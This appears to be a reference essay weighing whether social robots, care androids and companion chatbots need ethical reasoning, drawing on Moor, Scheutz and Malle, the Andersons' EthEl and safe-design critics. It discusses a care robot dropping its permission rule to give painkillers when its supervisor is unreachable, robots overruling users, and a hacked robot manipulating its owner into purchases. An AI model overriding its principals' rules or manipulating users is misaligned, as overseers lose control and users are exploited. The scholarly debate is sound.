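# Harms from Social Robots and Androids That Cannot Reason About Ethics

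## What it means for a machine to lack ethical reasoning

A social robot is a robot built to interact with people by speech, gesture or expression, and an android is a robot made to look human. These machines keep old people company, help to look after them and amuse children. Companion chatbots, which companies offer as friends, partners or confidants, do some of the same work without a body. Ethical reasoning is the ability to recognise that a situation raises a moral question, weigh the considerations and choose an act because of them. Philosophers and roboticists disagree about whether machines without this ability will do harm. Some expect harm unless engineers supply it. Others think that safe design is enough, or that no machine could have the ability.

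*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) describes an elderly person at home who asks a robot to fetch a fourth glass of wine. If the robot fetches it, has it contributed to a poor decision about health, or has it done what a good robot does? The example is part of an argument about robots that overrule their users, but it also helps separate four things that people confuse when they call a robot "ethical".

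A robot that serves drinks in a person's home can be safe without representing her health or her right to decide how she spends her evening. It only has to carry the glass without dropping it, keep off her feet, and perhaps stop serving at a limit its maker fixed in advance. To judge what is right, it would need to represent considerations like these. It would have to recognise that a fourth glass of wine raises a question that a fourth glass of water does not, and then weigh how drunk she already is and what medicines she takes against the fact that it is her house and her wine. A neighbour would do this in seconds and might well decide to pour the wine.

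Caring about what is right takes more than weighing the options. The neighbour can work out that another drink may lead to a fall, and she would also be upset if it did. A machine might do all the same weighing without caring about the result. Being answerable, finally, concerns what happens after the decision. If the woman has fallen on the stairs, her daughter can ask the neighbour what she was thinking, and can blame her. A robot might print out its reasons, but it is hard to see what punishing it would mean, so the daughter has to turn to the manufacturer, the owner or whoever chose the settings. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine made the decision and no person seems fully answerable for the harm.

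### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the philosopher James Moor. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), he called the weakest kind an ethical impact agent, meaning any machine that has ethical consequences, intended or not. His example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan instead use the example of a kettle that can burn your hand, and they call "agent" an odd word for something that does not act in any meaningful sense.

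An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine, for example, pays out the right amount, checks the balance and often caps daily withdrawals. The customer gets honest treatment even though nothing inside the machine represents honesty. Moor called this a built-in virtue and noted that machines can have built-in vices too, as when a virus makes a computer send spam.

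An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and uses them to decide. In Moor's phrase, it acts "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". Formosa and Ryan compare it to a chess program, which represents the board and the legal moves and calculates a good move. An explicit ethical agent would likewise represent the situation and some rules, norms or virtues, and calculate from them what to do. They give the example of EthEl, a system by the machine ethicists Michael and Susan Anderson for patients who refuse their medicine. Guided by the judgements of human experts, EthEl weighs the harm a missed dose may do against respect for the patient's choice, whereas a machine designed only for safety might press the patient to take every dose.

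Full ethical agents have all this and also consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity for thoughts that are about something). Moor's prime example is a normal adult human. He doubted that robots would become full ethical agents in the foreseeable future, if ever, and recommended aiming for explicit agents.

The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at UWE Bristol, worked on a robot that simulates the consequences of each possible action and then chooses by fixed rules for minimising harm. In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), he classed it as an explicit ethical agent. He also called it an "ethical zombie", because it has no choice about following its rules and cannot justify its actions afterwards. Winfield treated the ability to justify one's choices as a mark of a full ethical agent, whereas Moor expected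 it of explicit agents too and proposed assessing them by asking for their justifications. This difference matters more now than it did in 2015, because Winfield's robot could not justify its choices but a chatbot can write a plausible justification for almost anything. Winfield's short definition of a full ethical agent is a machine that makes moral judgements and justifies them, so a fluent enough program would meet it by writing such justifications.

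Formosa and Ryan also thought the explicit class was too broad, so they split it by scope. A single-domain machine ("Level 3a") handles the moral problems of one field. For example, the roboticist Ronald Arkin's Ethical Governor deals with the ethics of war, and the Andersons' MedEthEx advises doctors on medical dilemmas. A general-purpose machine ("Level 3b") could handle almost any moral situation, including those its designers didn't foresee, and would function like a full ethical agent but without consciousness. They thought engineers could already build simple single-domain machines, but that general-purpose ones were about as distant as human-level general AI. They defined an artificial moral agent as a machine that makes moral judgements and acts on them without a person's input at the time, and applied the term only to the explicit and full classes.

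The split is awkward for a home robot. EthEl deals with medicine, but a household will also raise the wine question, and a grandson may ask what his grandmother told the robot in private. A large language model, the kind of program behind current chatbots, can discuss all of these because it learned from a wide range of text rather than a rulebook for one field. Formosa and Ryan allow that a neural network trained on ethical data might count as an explicit agent if it can adjust its behaviour to new situations. But discussing a situation is a different ability from adjusting behaviour to it, and using the same phrase for the lack of either causes much confusion.

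### What "cannot reason about ethics" can mean

In the most literal sense, a machine that lacks ethical reasoning represents no ethical considerations. The wine robot of this type has a command, a map of the kitchen and an image of a bottle. It makes no moral judgment that could be wrong. Kettles, cash machines and robot vacuum cleaners don't represent ethical considerations either, and most people find nothing sinister in that.

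Another complaint is that the machine can state the ethical considerations but does not act on them. A robot with a language model may explain well why it should not serve a fourth glass of wine to an 80-year-old woman who takes sleeping pills, then reach for the bottle when she asks, because nothing connects its explanation to the system that controls its arm. A companion chatbot can fail in the same way if it explains what is wrong with flattery and flatters the user two messages later. Experiments are needed to find out how often current models behave this way.

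Other critics would grant that a machine can reach the right verdict and act on it, but still deny that it reasons about ethics, because it does not understand what it is doing. On this view, the robot that declines to pour and mentions the sleeping pills understands no more than a smoke alarm does. Moor argued that a chess computer plays well without consciousness. What matters is that it receives the relevant information and processes it acceptably, and he saw no reason why ethics should be different. The analogy is weaker than it looks, since a chess game ends in a result that both players accept. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins make this point about crash dilemmas for self-driving cars, where people still disagree about the correct decision even when they know all the facts.

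These complaints require different kinds of evidence. A cash machine's design shows whether it represents honesty, while testing whether a chatbot acts on what it says requires comparing its statements with its behaviour over many trials. It is unclear whether any amount of behaviour could show that a machine understands, which is partly why that argument has lasted so long.

People on opposite sides of the debate over moral machines often mean different things when they say that a robot lacks ethical reasoning. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz, whom van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote at length, wants robots that can detect and resolve morally charged situations. He worries about machines built without any representation of moral considerations, which engineers can try to add. Noel Sharkey, whom they also quote, calls the word "moral" a linguistic Trojan horse when people apply it to machines,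 because it brings in human concepts that are no part of how a computer works. His objection is that machines don't understand morality. Both could be right about the same robot, since it might do less damage with some representation of its user's interests and it might still be misleading to call the result moral.

### Moral situations, moral roles and kinds of harm

A machine that lacks ethical reasoning in all these senses may still be harmless, depending on the job people give it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home works among frail people it could hurt, but its trainers make sure it is safe and reliable, and nobody requires it to reason about ethics. For a machine, Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the example of Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and links patterns in the caller's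 breathing and speech to the risk of a heart attack. Lives depend on these calls, but Corti only passes its finding to the operator, who decides what to do and bears the responsibility.

This works well where a person decides whether to act on the machine's output. It is harder to apply to a robot alone in a flat with its owner. If the family has set the robot to monitor their mother's drinking, they have given it a moral role, even if they wouldn't describe it that way. If they have given it no such instruction, it has no formal moral role, but it still makes a decision whether it fetches her wine or not, and it has no operator to consult. Formosa and Ryan see the same difficulty in a self-driving car during emergency braking, when there is no time to involve a human.

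People in this debate worry about personal, social and cultural harms. Personal harm falls on the individual who uses the machine. For example, a child may grow so attached to a robot that she finds it harder to form bonds with people. Social harm is damage to relations between people, as when relatives or a care home treat a robot as a reason to leave a lonely old man without human company. Cultural harm is a decline in the habits and abilities that a whole society shares. The usual example is moral deskilling, in which people hand moral decisions to machines and lose their moral skills through lack of practice.

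Formosa and Ryan discuss all of these examples and take them as grounds for caution about particular uses, not for giving up on moral machines. Deskilling differs from the other examples in that giving robots ethical reasoning would not remove the danger and might cause it, because people will hand over moral decisions most readily to a machine that seems to make them well. Formosa and Ryan also observe that one such machine in a laboratory deskills nobody, so the concern depends on how widely people use them.

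### The machines people live with in late 2026

The typical household robot is still a vacuum cleaner or a lawnmower. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, reports in *service robots see global growth boom* that close to 20 million consumer service robots were sold in 2024, 11% more than the year before, and that most were for domestic tasks such as floor cleaning. Shipments of professional robots rose by 24% in 2025 but reached only almost 250,000, and nearly half of those robots move goods, according to the IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026). Van Wynsberghe and Robbins cited an IFR figure of 41,060 for 2015, so shipments have grown about sixfold in a decade, though the two totals may not be exactly comparable because the IFR now counts medical robots separately.

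These statistics leave out much of what matters here. Counts of robots exclude companion chatbots because they have no body. A talking toy may be a plush animal with a microphone and an internet connection, and it can run on the same sort of language model as a chatbot. Researchers have at least studied care robots. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* describes a 2025 review of 41 studies of robots in later life, covering emotional support, physical assistance and health management. The review found benefits for depression and quality of life, but also concerns about usability and safety.

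Humanoids for the home have only just gone on sale. The Chinese company PrimeBOT began delivering its first personal robots on 1 October 2026, at prices from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000), and announced its 10,000th unit on 8 November, according to the state-run Global Times article *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. The article also cites a market research firm's estimates that AgiBot shipped about 8,400 humanoids and Unitree 5,900 in the first half of 2026. These figures cover output and shipments, and many of the machines will have gone to businesses. Unitree's founder expects commercial services to adopt robots faster than households will.

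Such robots still have modest abilities in the home. The American firm Figure says that its humanoid completed 56% of whole-task trials, such as making a bed or folding towels, in 30 homes it had never been in. Gulf News, in *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, notes that these are the company's own results, without independent peer review, and that the robot is not yet a consumer product. Another American firm, 1X, is taking orders for its home humanoid NEO at $20,000. It promises the first US deliveries in 2026, with deliveries elsewhere starting in 2027 at the earliest.

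At first, NEO will do only basic chores by itself. For harder tasks, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset steers the robot remotely. In one early press trial, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge, with a person controlling every movement. If an owner asked for a fourth glass of wine during such a session, the request would go to the human operator.

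## The case that social robots need ethical reasoning to avoid harm

A remote operator can decide about the wine only while the connection works. Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing* (2014), describe a case where it fails. A robot looks after a largely immobile patient at home. It prepares food and checks that the patient takes the right medicine, but it must ask a remote supervisor before giving any drug. After a very bad night, the patient wakes in excruciating pain. The robot offers to help find a more comfortable position, but the patient asks for painkillers. As far as the robot can tell, they are appropriate and have no side effects. It calls the supervisor repeatedly but cannot get through.

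Scheutz, the roboticist quoted earlier, and Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, express the problem in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. If the patient is in pain, the robot ought to give the drug. If the robot has no permission, it ought not to give the drug. Here the patient is in pain and the robot has no permission, so a program that applies these rules correctly derives that the robot ought both to give the drug and to withhold it, which is impossible.

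They also outline a solution based on Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can". The robot cannot reach the supervisor, so it cannot have a duty to obtain permission. It may then drop the ban on acting without permission, give the painkillers and record its reasoning for the supervisor to read later. Dropping the ban is doubtful, because a clinic may have made the rule precisely for times when nobody is there to check. A robot that dropped a safeguard whenever the wireless failed would also alarm most nurses. Still, a human carer would have to weigh the same considerations, which a robot with only the two rules cannot do.

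### The argument, premise by premise

In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz makes a general argument from cases like this. He argues that robots make some decisions by themselves in an "open" world, where they encounter people and events that no designer anticipated. Built-in precautions cover only the cases the designers thought of. He thinks letting the robot learn doesn't solve the problem, because designers have even less control over a robot that learns.

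His examples are hypothetical but ordinary. A cat jumps onto a stationary robot vacuum cleaner and sprains its ankle leaping off when the machine suddenly starts. A baby doll cries so realistically that the toddler holding it cries too. In a warehouse, a delivery robot detects a worker nearby and stops, as its obstacle avoidance requires, and the worker runs into it. None of these machines detects that it has hurt anyone, so none can learn to avoid doing it again.

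These cases support the claim that precautions fail in unforeseen situations. They are weaker evidence that moral reasoning would have helped, because a vacuum cleaner that started slowly would have spared the cat, and even a kind person can startle a cat.

The next premise is that any ordinary decision can become a moral one. This happens to a decision that affects several people when its consequences change so that every available action harms one of them and spares another. The harm can be minor. In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson (2010) imagine a robot in the dayroom of an assisted-living facility, where two residents want the television remote at the same time for different programmes. The robot gives it to one of them and explains to the other that she watched her favourite show the day before. Malle gives more serious examples in an interview with Brown University (2014), such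 as a self-driving car whose drunk owner wants to take the wheel because his child is having a seizure.

This shows that a robot could face a dilemma almost anywhere, but not how often one would. The case for building moral reasoning into a household robot depends partly on that frequency. Scheutz thinks robots will "almost certainly" face such situations, which is plausible for a care robot that works all day with a sick person but less so for a robotic lawnmower.

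Scheutz considers several ways to patch a robot's decision rules and describes how each can fail. Engineers could give the robot a list of forbidden actions, but it may then do nothing, and sometimes inaction causes the harm. They could also forbid inaction and tell the robot to pick the best permitted action, but it may face a situation in which every option is forbidden. They could then let it choose the option with the highest utility, which is the robot's own measure of costs and benefits. That measure may not include moral harm. For example, a robot might leave a badly wounded person on the ground and wait for help because carrying him to hospital would use too much energy.

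Adding moral harms to the calculation creates more problems. Someone has to decide how to weigh a broken leg against battery use, and the answer may have to change with the situation. The robot may not know who will be hurt, and may not have time to find out. Scheutz concludes that robots need explicit representations of norms and values and a way to reason with them, as people do, when they lack the numbers to calculate. Moor calls a robot that can do this an explicit ethical agent.

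The last premise is that people expect robots to follow norms, which range from etiquette to law. Scheutz (2017), in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents*, argues that machines in human settings will have to meet these expectations or risk causing harm. There is some evidence for the premise. Malle and Scheutz, in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, cite experiments in which people readily blamed a robot for violating a norm, both in imagined scenarios and face to face.

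Scheutz concludes from this that autonomous robots will harm people despite standard safety precautions, and that moral competence is the only way to minimise the harm short of banning the robots, which he considers unrealistic. He doesn't claim that a morally competent robot would never hurt anyone, since in a true dilemma someone is harmed whatever the robot does.

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist, and Colin Allen, a philosopher, had reached a similar conclusion with less reliance on dilemmas. Their book *Moral Machines* (2008) distinguishes operational morality, where designers and users make all the moral decisions, from functional morality, where the machine itself can assess and respond to moral considerations. As machines gain autonomy, designers can foresee less of their behavior, so the machines must do more of the assessment themselves. Wallach and Allen do not think a machine has to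 be conscious to do this. *Machine Ethics Panel at the AAAI 2008 Fall Symposium* (2008), a post on their Moral Machines blog, extends the point to simple devices. It reports on a meeting about technology for elderly care, where a video of a simple mobile robot was used to show that even seemingly innocuous systems need an ethical dimension.

If a carer had to watch a care robot all day because it couldn't reason about ethics, the robot would not replace much of the carer's work. Care robots are supposed to relieve a shortage of carers and let people stay longer in their own homes. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn points out in *Machine ethics in care* that this presupposes robots that work without permanent supervision.

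### What a morally competent robot would need

*Moral Competence in Social Robots* (Malle and Scheutz, 2014) divides moral competence into four components. In their later paper on social partners, Malle and Scheutz separate moral vocabulary from norms, which makes five. A robot can have some of these components and lack others, so it helps to consider what goes wrong when each is missing.

Ethical reasoning depends on a system of norms. People follow different norms in an office than in a bathroom, and with a friend than with a stranger, and they adjust when they move to a new country. They also connect specific rules to general values, for example by not interrupting an old man as a way of respecting him. Without such a system, a robot might follow its owner into the bathroom to deliver a phone message, because its task is the same in every room.

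Malle and Scheutz, in *Learning How to Behave*, say it is impossible to program all these norms in advance and want robots to learn the norms of the place where they work. But Scheutz also warns that learning reduces the designers' control. A robot that learns norms from a household may learn bad ones, such as ignoring what the grandfather says.

A moral vocabulary includes words for norms, violations of norms, and responses to violations, such as blame, excuse and forgiveness. A robot without this vocabulary could not make use of a complaint. If a resident told it that giving away the remote was unfair, it could not connect the word "unfair" to anything.

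Robots also need moral cognition, the ability to detect violations and judge the people responsible. Malle and Scheutz use the sentence "Sharon took a t-shirt out of the store without paying", which about 75% of people read as describing an intentional act. More context can make it clear whether she meant to take the shirt, such as that she was homeless and needed one, or that she forgot to take it off after trying it on. A robot that couldn't make this distinction could report a forgetful visitor as a thief. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* says that robots that carry out safety checks for people with mild cognitive impairment will need ethical guidance. Without it, a robot might, for example, treat a neighbour who came in because she heard a fall as an intruder.

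Detecting violations is little use if a robot does not apply the norms to its own plans. Malle and Scheutz observe that young children can often notice when a rule is broken long before they can reliably follow it. Scheutz and Malle began applying norms in the part of their laboratory's robot software that carries out actions. Before each action, the program checks whether it is on a list of forbidden actions. If it is, the program looks for an alternative. If it finds none and the robot has a moral reasoning module, that module assesses whether refusing would be worse than breaking the rule. The program records each of these steps.

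The robot's decision in the painkiller case would depend entirely on that module, which Scheutz and Malle had yet to supply. They also wanted the robot to avoid forbidden states, such as a patient being dehydrated, because a person can name a state more easily than list all the actions that lead to it. Avoiding forbidden states is much harder to compute than avoiding forbidden actions, because the robot has to infer whether its action would bring the state about, and that reasoning might never finish.

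The remaining component is moral communication. A robot that had broken the rule and given the painkillers would need to tell the supervisor why. People expect reasons for a deliberate violation and causes for an accident, so the robot would need to give a reason, such as "the patient was in agony and you were unreachable", rather than a cause, such as "my arm moved". Tone also matters. Malle and Scheutz think a person would be upset to hear a robot state coldly that a man "deserves a significant amount of blame for hitting the child in the face".

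They do not conclude that robots must have feelings. If a robot reduces people's pain by carefully considering their states, they argue, few would deny that it is acting morally just because it feels no pain. It can show that it cares by what it attends to and helps with. But their framework lists what ordinary people expect of one another, and they say it doesn't determine what "true" moral competence is. A robot could therefore meet many of these expectations by giving a convincing impression of moral competence, which becomes a problem once people grow attached to it.

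### EthEl and the refused tablet

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, use the name EthEl, short for "ethical elder care robot", for a full system that would do many jobs in a care home. They demonstrated a single job on a small humanoid called Nao: reminding a patient to take medicine and telling an overseer, typically a doctor, when the patient refuses.

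The robot weighs three duties: to secure the benefit of the medicine, to prevent the harm of missing it, and to respect the autonomy of the patient, whom the Andersons assume to be a competent adult. Each is a prima facie duty, which normally binds but can give way to another. The Andersons took the duties for their earlier medical adviser, MedEthEx, from a standard work on biomedical ethics by Beauchamp and Childress, as they explained on the Moral Machines blog (2008) in corrections to Wallach and Allen's book.

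Anderson and Anderson used a learning program to derive the rule for balancing the duties. They gave it particular cases together with the decisions that people judged correct, and it used inductive logic to find a principle that fitted them. Under this principle, a healthcare robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever not doing so would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. A threat of harm is therefore enough to justify overriding the patient's autonomy, while a lost benefit has to be large.

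The robot stops learning before it is deployed, so it cannot revise its principle while it is with a patient. This addresses some of Scheutz's worry about learning machines.

For each medicine, the overseer enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, and how long that harm would take to occur. The overseer also enters the greatest benefit the patient can expect and how long it would take to lose that benefit. The robot uses these values to calculate how far each duty is satisfied or violated, and it repeats the calculation as time passes.

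Suppose a patient is due to take a heart tablet at ten o'clock, and missing it could cause serious harm within four hours. The robot offers the tablet at ten, and the patient refuses. Little harm can have built up yet, so the robot accepts the refusal for now. As the hours pass, the robot increasingly violates its duty to prevent harm, until reminding the patient again becomes better than leaving them in peace. If the patient still refuses when harm becomes a real possibility, the robot emails the overseer.

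If the medicine would instead only make the patient a little more comfortable, and missing it does no harm, the robot offers it and accepts the patient's refusal. It has no reason to call anyone, because its duties to prevent harm and provide benefit never become pressing enough to outweigh the patient's autonomy.

Slides by Anderson and Anderson (2017) show the arithmetic of a later version more clearly. They score six possible actions against seven duties in a situation where the robot ends up giving a reminder. A positive number means the action satisfies the duty, and a negative number means the action violates it. Every action scores zero on three of the duties at this moment, including preventing harm. The scores for the other four are as follows:

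| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for work | Do the patient good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind the patient | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Charge the battery | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Seek a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Engage the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn the patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Notifying the overseer violates autonomy twice as severely as warning the patient does, and because no harm is expected, nothing offsets that violation. The row totals don't determine the robot's choice, because reminding, charging and seeking a task all total −1. The robot reminds the patient because its principle gives priority to keeping the commitment in this case.

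A robot that follows only a timetable would announce both medicines at the set hour, and its designer would have to choose how it responds to a refusal. Calling a carer every time would override the patient's choice about a trivial comfort, while never calling would let the patient skip the heart tablet. A careful designer could enter a separate instruction for each drug, such as "call after two hours" for the heart tablet and "do not call" for the other. This robot would do much the same as EthEl without representing autonomy at all, which is roughly how defenders of safe design would reply.

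A principle should have an advantage when duties combine in ways that no one listed. In the Andersons' account of a day in the care home, the robot EthEl is doing its rounds when a distressed resident asks for a nurse. Preventing harm overrides its ordinary tasks, so EthEl fetches a nurse and then returns to its rounds. The Andersons also value the principle because the robot can cite it when someone asks why it acted. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes how they and the computer scientist Vincent Berenz later extended the approach to a wider range of eldercare tasks, in simulation and on a real robot.

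But the medication robot would be little help on the morning Scheutz and Malle describe. It relies on a doctor's earlier decision about how harmful each missed dose is, and its last resort is to contact that doctor. The Andersons accept this limitation because they think that ethicists would agree about most situations a robot meets in a narrow job, and that machines should not decide for themselves where ethicists disagree. Scheutz wants robots to reason morally largely because of dilemmas on which people disagree, but the Andersons think a robot should not be left to handle those dilemmas alone.

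### Practical wisdom

The philosopher John Sullins doubts that a principle of this kind can be enough. His paper *Artificial Phronesis and the Social Robot* takes the word *phronesis* from Aristotle, who used it for practical wisdom, the skill of seeing what a particular situation calls for. People acquire this skill through practice, and it lets them quickly rule out the many wrong actions and find the few right ones, even though the right ones are often harder and require more sacrifice. It does not consist of deductions of the form "in situation x, always do y".

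Sullins argues that every important situation happens only once in a person's life, so information about past situations is never fully sufficient. A social robot has only its programming and what it has learned from past data. If practical wisdom, or phronesis, is a real ability that neither can supply, the robot can never form meaningful relations with people. Sullins therefore thinks designers will fail to bring robots into daily life unless they solve the problem of artificial phronesis.

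The refused tablet shows the argument's appeal. A nurse might notice that the patient has refused since her sister's funeral on Tuesday, and sit down with her instead of repeating the reminder. EthEl has no input for a funeral, but this may only show that it has too few inputs. The nurse has never met this exact situation either, and she draws on her experience with other bereaved patients. Learning from past situations may still carry over to new ones, even if no two are identical.

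Sullins leaves room for this possibility. He suggests that if the philosopher John Dewey succeeded in grounding practical wisdom in nature, other kinds of agents might have it too. In *Inner Dialog as a Step Towards Artificial Phronesis*, Sullins (2023) explores whether a robot's inner speech, a running commentary on its own task, could help test for aspects of practical wisdom. Groff and Symons (2023) are more pessimistic. They hold that Aristotle's idea of full virtue cannot be straightforwardly treated as an algorithm, and they use it to look for the limits of artificial wisdom.

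### One-way bonds

Sullins worries that robots without practical wisdom cannot have meaningful relations with people. Scheutz, in *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots* (2011), worries that people will still form one-way bonds with robots, becoming emotionally attached to machines that have no feelings or obligations in return.

Scheutz argues that human emotional mechanisms evolved among beings who shared them, so attachment usually came with some protection. A friend who is tempted to take advantage of you can feel empathy beforehand and guilt afterwards. A robot that moves by itself and seems to respond can make people attached to it, but it has no such feelings to restrain it. Scheutz gives the example of a hacker who takes over a personal robot and uses its relationship with its owner to make her buy products. He observes that the robot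 will most likely be unable to feel bad about it.

People can become attached even to a robot that wasn't designed for affection. In his later paper on moral competency, Scheutz describes a robot built only to help a disabled person with daily chores. Over time the owner becomes deeply grateful and then attached, but the robot cannot be emotionally available in the way its behaviour suggests.

Scheutz writes that social robots could harm human societies and "possibly completely destroy" them by exploiting these emotional mechanisms. Ruining a society is far more than getting an owner to overspend, but it is easier to imagine if a single company or attacker controls the robots in millions of homes and can manipulate all of their owners at once. Even so, human swindlers have always exploited trust despite being capable of guilt, and societies have survived them. Scheutz says only that empathy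 and guilt might prevent such exploitation under normal circumstances.

His remedy is to give complex robots mechanisms for processing affect, which could become the basis for feelings about themselves and others. The robot would then have something like a friend's restraint. This looks fragile in the hacker example, because someone who controls the robot's software can switch off its guilt, so ordinary computer security may protect the owner better. The remedy is more useful when nobody has broken in and the robot would otherwise use its owner's affection as a means to some goal.

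Giving a robot affect could also strengthen its owner's bond with it, because an owner who sees a robot look sorry has one more reason to believe that it loves her. Engineers could try to avoid this by letting affect guide the robot's choices without showing in its face or voice. But Malle and Scheutz expect people to want some display of concern from a robot that makes moral judgements, so the robot that people accept most readily as a moral partner may also be the one they grow most attached to. This objection would lose much of its force if the robot really felt something, since the bond would no longer be one-way, but a robot that only processed signals labelled "guilt" would make a one-way bond look mutual. Scheutz's remedy therefore depends on whether machines can have feelings, which is much harder to establish than whether they can follow norms.

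Scheutz has since co-written *Examining attachment to robots* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, 2022), which also recommends rethinking relationships with social robots so that people keep the benefits of attachment with less risk of deception and subconscious influence. Studies of users are needed to determine how large those risks are in practice. The CNRS Ethics Committee (2024), which advises France's national research centre, has called for large, long-term studies in realistic conditions.

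Some designers rely on simpler precautions. ElliQ, a companion robot for the home, looks like a desk lamp and has no face. According to *Building a Companion* (Berlinger, 2026), it can track medicines and notify a caregiver if its user feels unwell, but it cannot access financial data even if the user asks. A limit like this stops a robot from spending its owner's money, but it would not stop the hacker in Scheutz's example, who only needs the robot to persuade the owner to spend it herself.

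## The case that safe design is enough

ElliQ's limit on financial data works even though the robot doesn't understand why emptying its owner's account would be wrong. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think engineers should handle any dangerous robot this way. A lift door has a sensor so that it doesn't close on people, a lawnmower has a guard around its blades, and a cooker has a light that shows when the hob is hot. If a machine is still dangerous, people limit where they use it, as when they keep chainsaws out of nurseries. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think machine ethicists are the first to suggest solving a safety problem with moral reasoning.

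### Where fixed precautions work

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that Scheutz's demand for moral competence would cover too many machines. Industrial robots would need it because they have injured and sometimes killed workers. An internet-connected fridge or alarm clock would need it too, because leaked data can lead to blackmail or a refused mortgage. They call this conclusion untenable. Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster only has to work safely and reliably, but they deny that the same is true of every machine that could hurt someone.

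Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer Scheutz's point about unforeseen situations with the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its designers cannot predict its next move, but this does no harm because it can only play Go. Robbins later called this kind of restriction "envelopment". A dishwasher works inside a box, so it cannot hit anyone, while a humanoid robot washing dishes at the sink might. The equivalent for self-driving cars would be a zone closed to pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers.

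Formosa and Ryan object that such zones would leave everyone outside them exposed to human drivers, whom they consider more dangerous. A person or an animal could also get into the zone. A family home is at least as hard to close off as a road, but a maker can restrict what a robot does as well as where it goes. A robot that carries things but cannot open bottles, give drugs or lock doors will avoid many of the cases in this debate, though it will also be less useful to someone who can't open a bottle herself.

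Even some machine ethicists accept that fixed rules can cover many cases. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) contains separate replies to van Wynsberghe and Robbins from eight people, who often disagree. One of them, Alejandro Rosas of the National University of Colombia, thinks that the care robots of the time needed no moral reasoning. In his view, a patient's needs are facts, and a designer who has already thought about the ethics can write rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x". He thinks this approach probably fails when a robot has to make the patient feel cared for in a way that resembles love or friendship. Companies offer companion machines for that purpose, so his concession applies more to robots that lift patients than to robots that keep them company.

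### Owned tools and answerable people

If a lift door crushes someone's hand, she complains to the manufacturer or the owner of the building rather than blaming the door. Several critics of moral machines want responsibility for robots to work the same way. As van Wynsberghe and Robbins summarise her position, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in a chapter called *Robots should be slaves* that robots should remain in the service of their owners. She held that people are responsible for robots' existence and abilities because they will own them, and that designers should deliberately avoid making robots moral agents. Johnson and Miller similarly want designs that keep responsibility "tethered to humans".

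Amanda Sharkey, a robot ethicist, wants engineers to aim for "safe" machines and stop calling them "ethical". *Artificial Moral Agents* (Reiter, Norman and colleagues, 2025) explains her view that people cannot pass their responsibility on to a machine. However autonomous it seems, people had a part in making or training it, so its output is never completely independent of them.

But a robot could weigh moral considerations while its manufacturer remained liable for the result. The Andersons, who are also co-authors of Poulsen's, want to blame human designers and builders when a machine behaves unethically. They are glad that their robots lack the qualities that make people morally responsible. Fabio Fossa, of the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa, says that Bryson and Johnson oppose machines that count as full, responsible moral agents. He thinks their principles leave room for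 tools that take moral constraints into account, though he is less sure about Sharkey's. Keeping people responsible doesn't rule out a robot like EthEl, so the two sides are closer on this point than they seem.

The choice of words may still matter in practice. Formosa and Ryan point out that people readily blame robots, which can draw blame away from the developer. That would benefit a company that sells its robot as "ethical".

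Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also worry that calling a robot "moral" encourages users to believe that it cares about them or has feelings. This could make the robot more desirable and its maker richer, while the user enters a relationship based on a fiction. They distinguish trust from reliance, since someone feels betrayed when a person she trusted lets her down but only disappointed when a machine breaks. The measures they call for don't require a robot that reasons about ethics. A company that wants the public to trust a robot's algorithm should open it to inspection. Trust in designers requires a code of conduct, and trust in the development process requires standards and certificates, as with Fairtrade goods.

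Erica Neely of Ohio Northern University replies in Poulsen and colleagues that most ethical theories don't depend on feelings. Utilitarians ask what produces the most utility, and Kantians ask which rules every rational being could follow, so a machine could be moral in either sense without feeling anything. This is a good philosophical answer, but a widower who doesn't know these theories may still take the word "moral" on the box to mean that the robot has feelings. The Andersons share some of this worry, since they think it is wrong to fool vulnerable people into believing that robots have feelings for them.

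Winfield also doubts that ethical robots would win more trust, and noted in 2019 that nobody had tested this in field trials. He would rather have a care robot that can answer questions such as "what would you do if I fell down?", so that its owner learns to predict its behavior. A robot with fixed rules could answer that question too, perhaps more reliably than one that reasons about ethics.

### When the machine overrules its user

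In the film *Robot & Frank* (2012), a retired burglar persuades his care robot to help him steal again. Some machine ethicists want robots that can refuse such requests. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that a robot able to refuse a bad request can also interfere with a reasonable one. In their example, a couple are drinking at home when an argument turns violent. The woman runs to her car, but its breathalyser detects alcohol and the engine won't start. A strict believer in rules might say nobody should ever drive after drinking. A utilitarian might start the engine to save her life, but not if she would then crash and hurt two other people.

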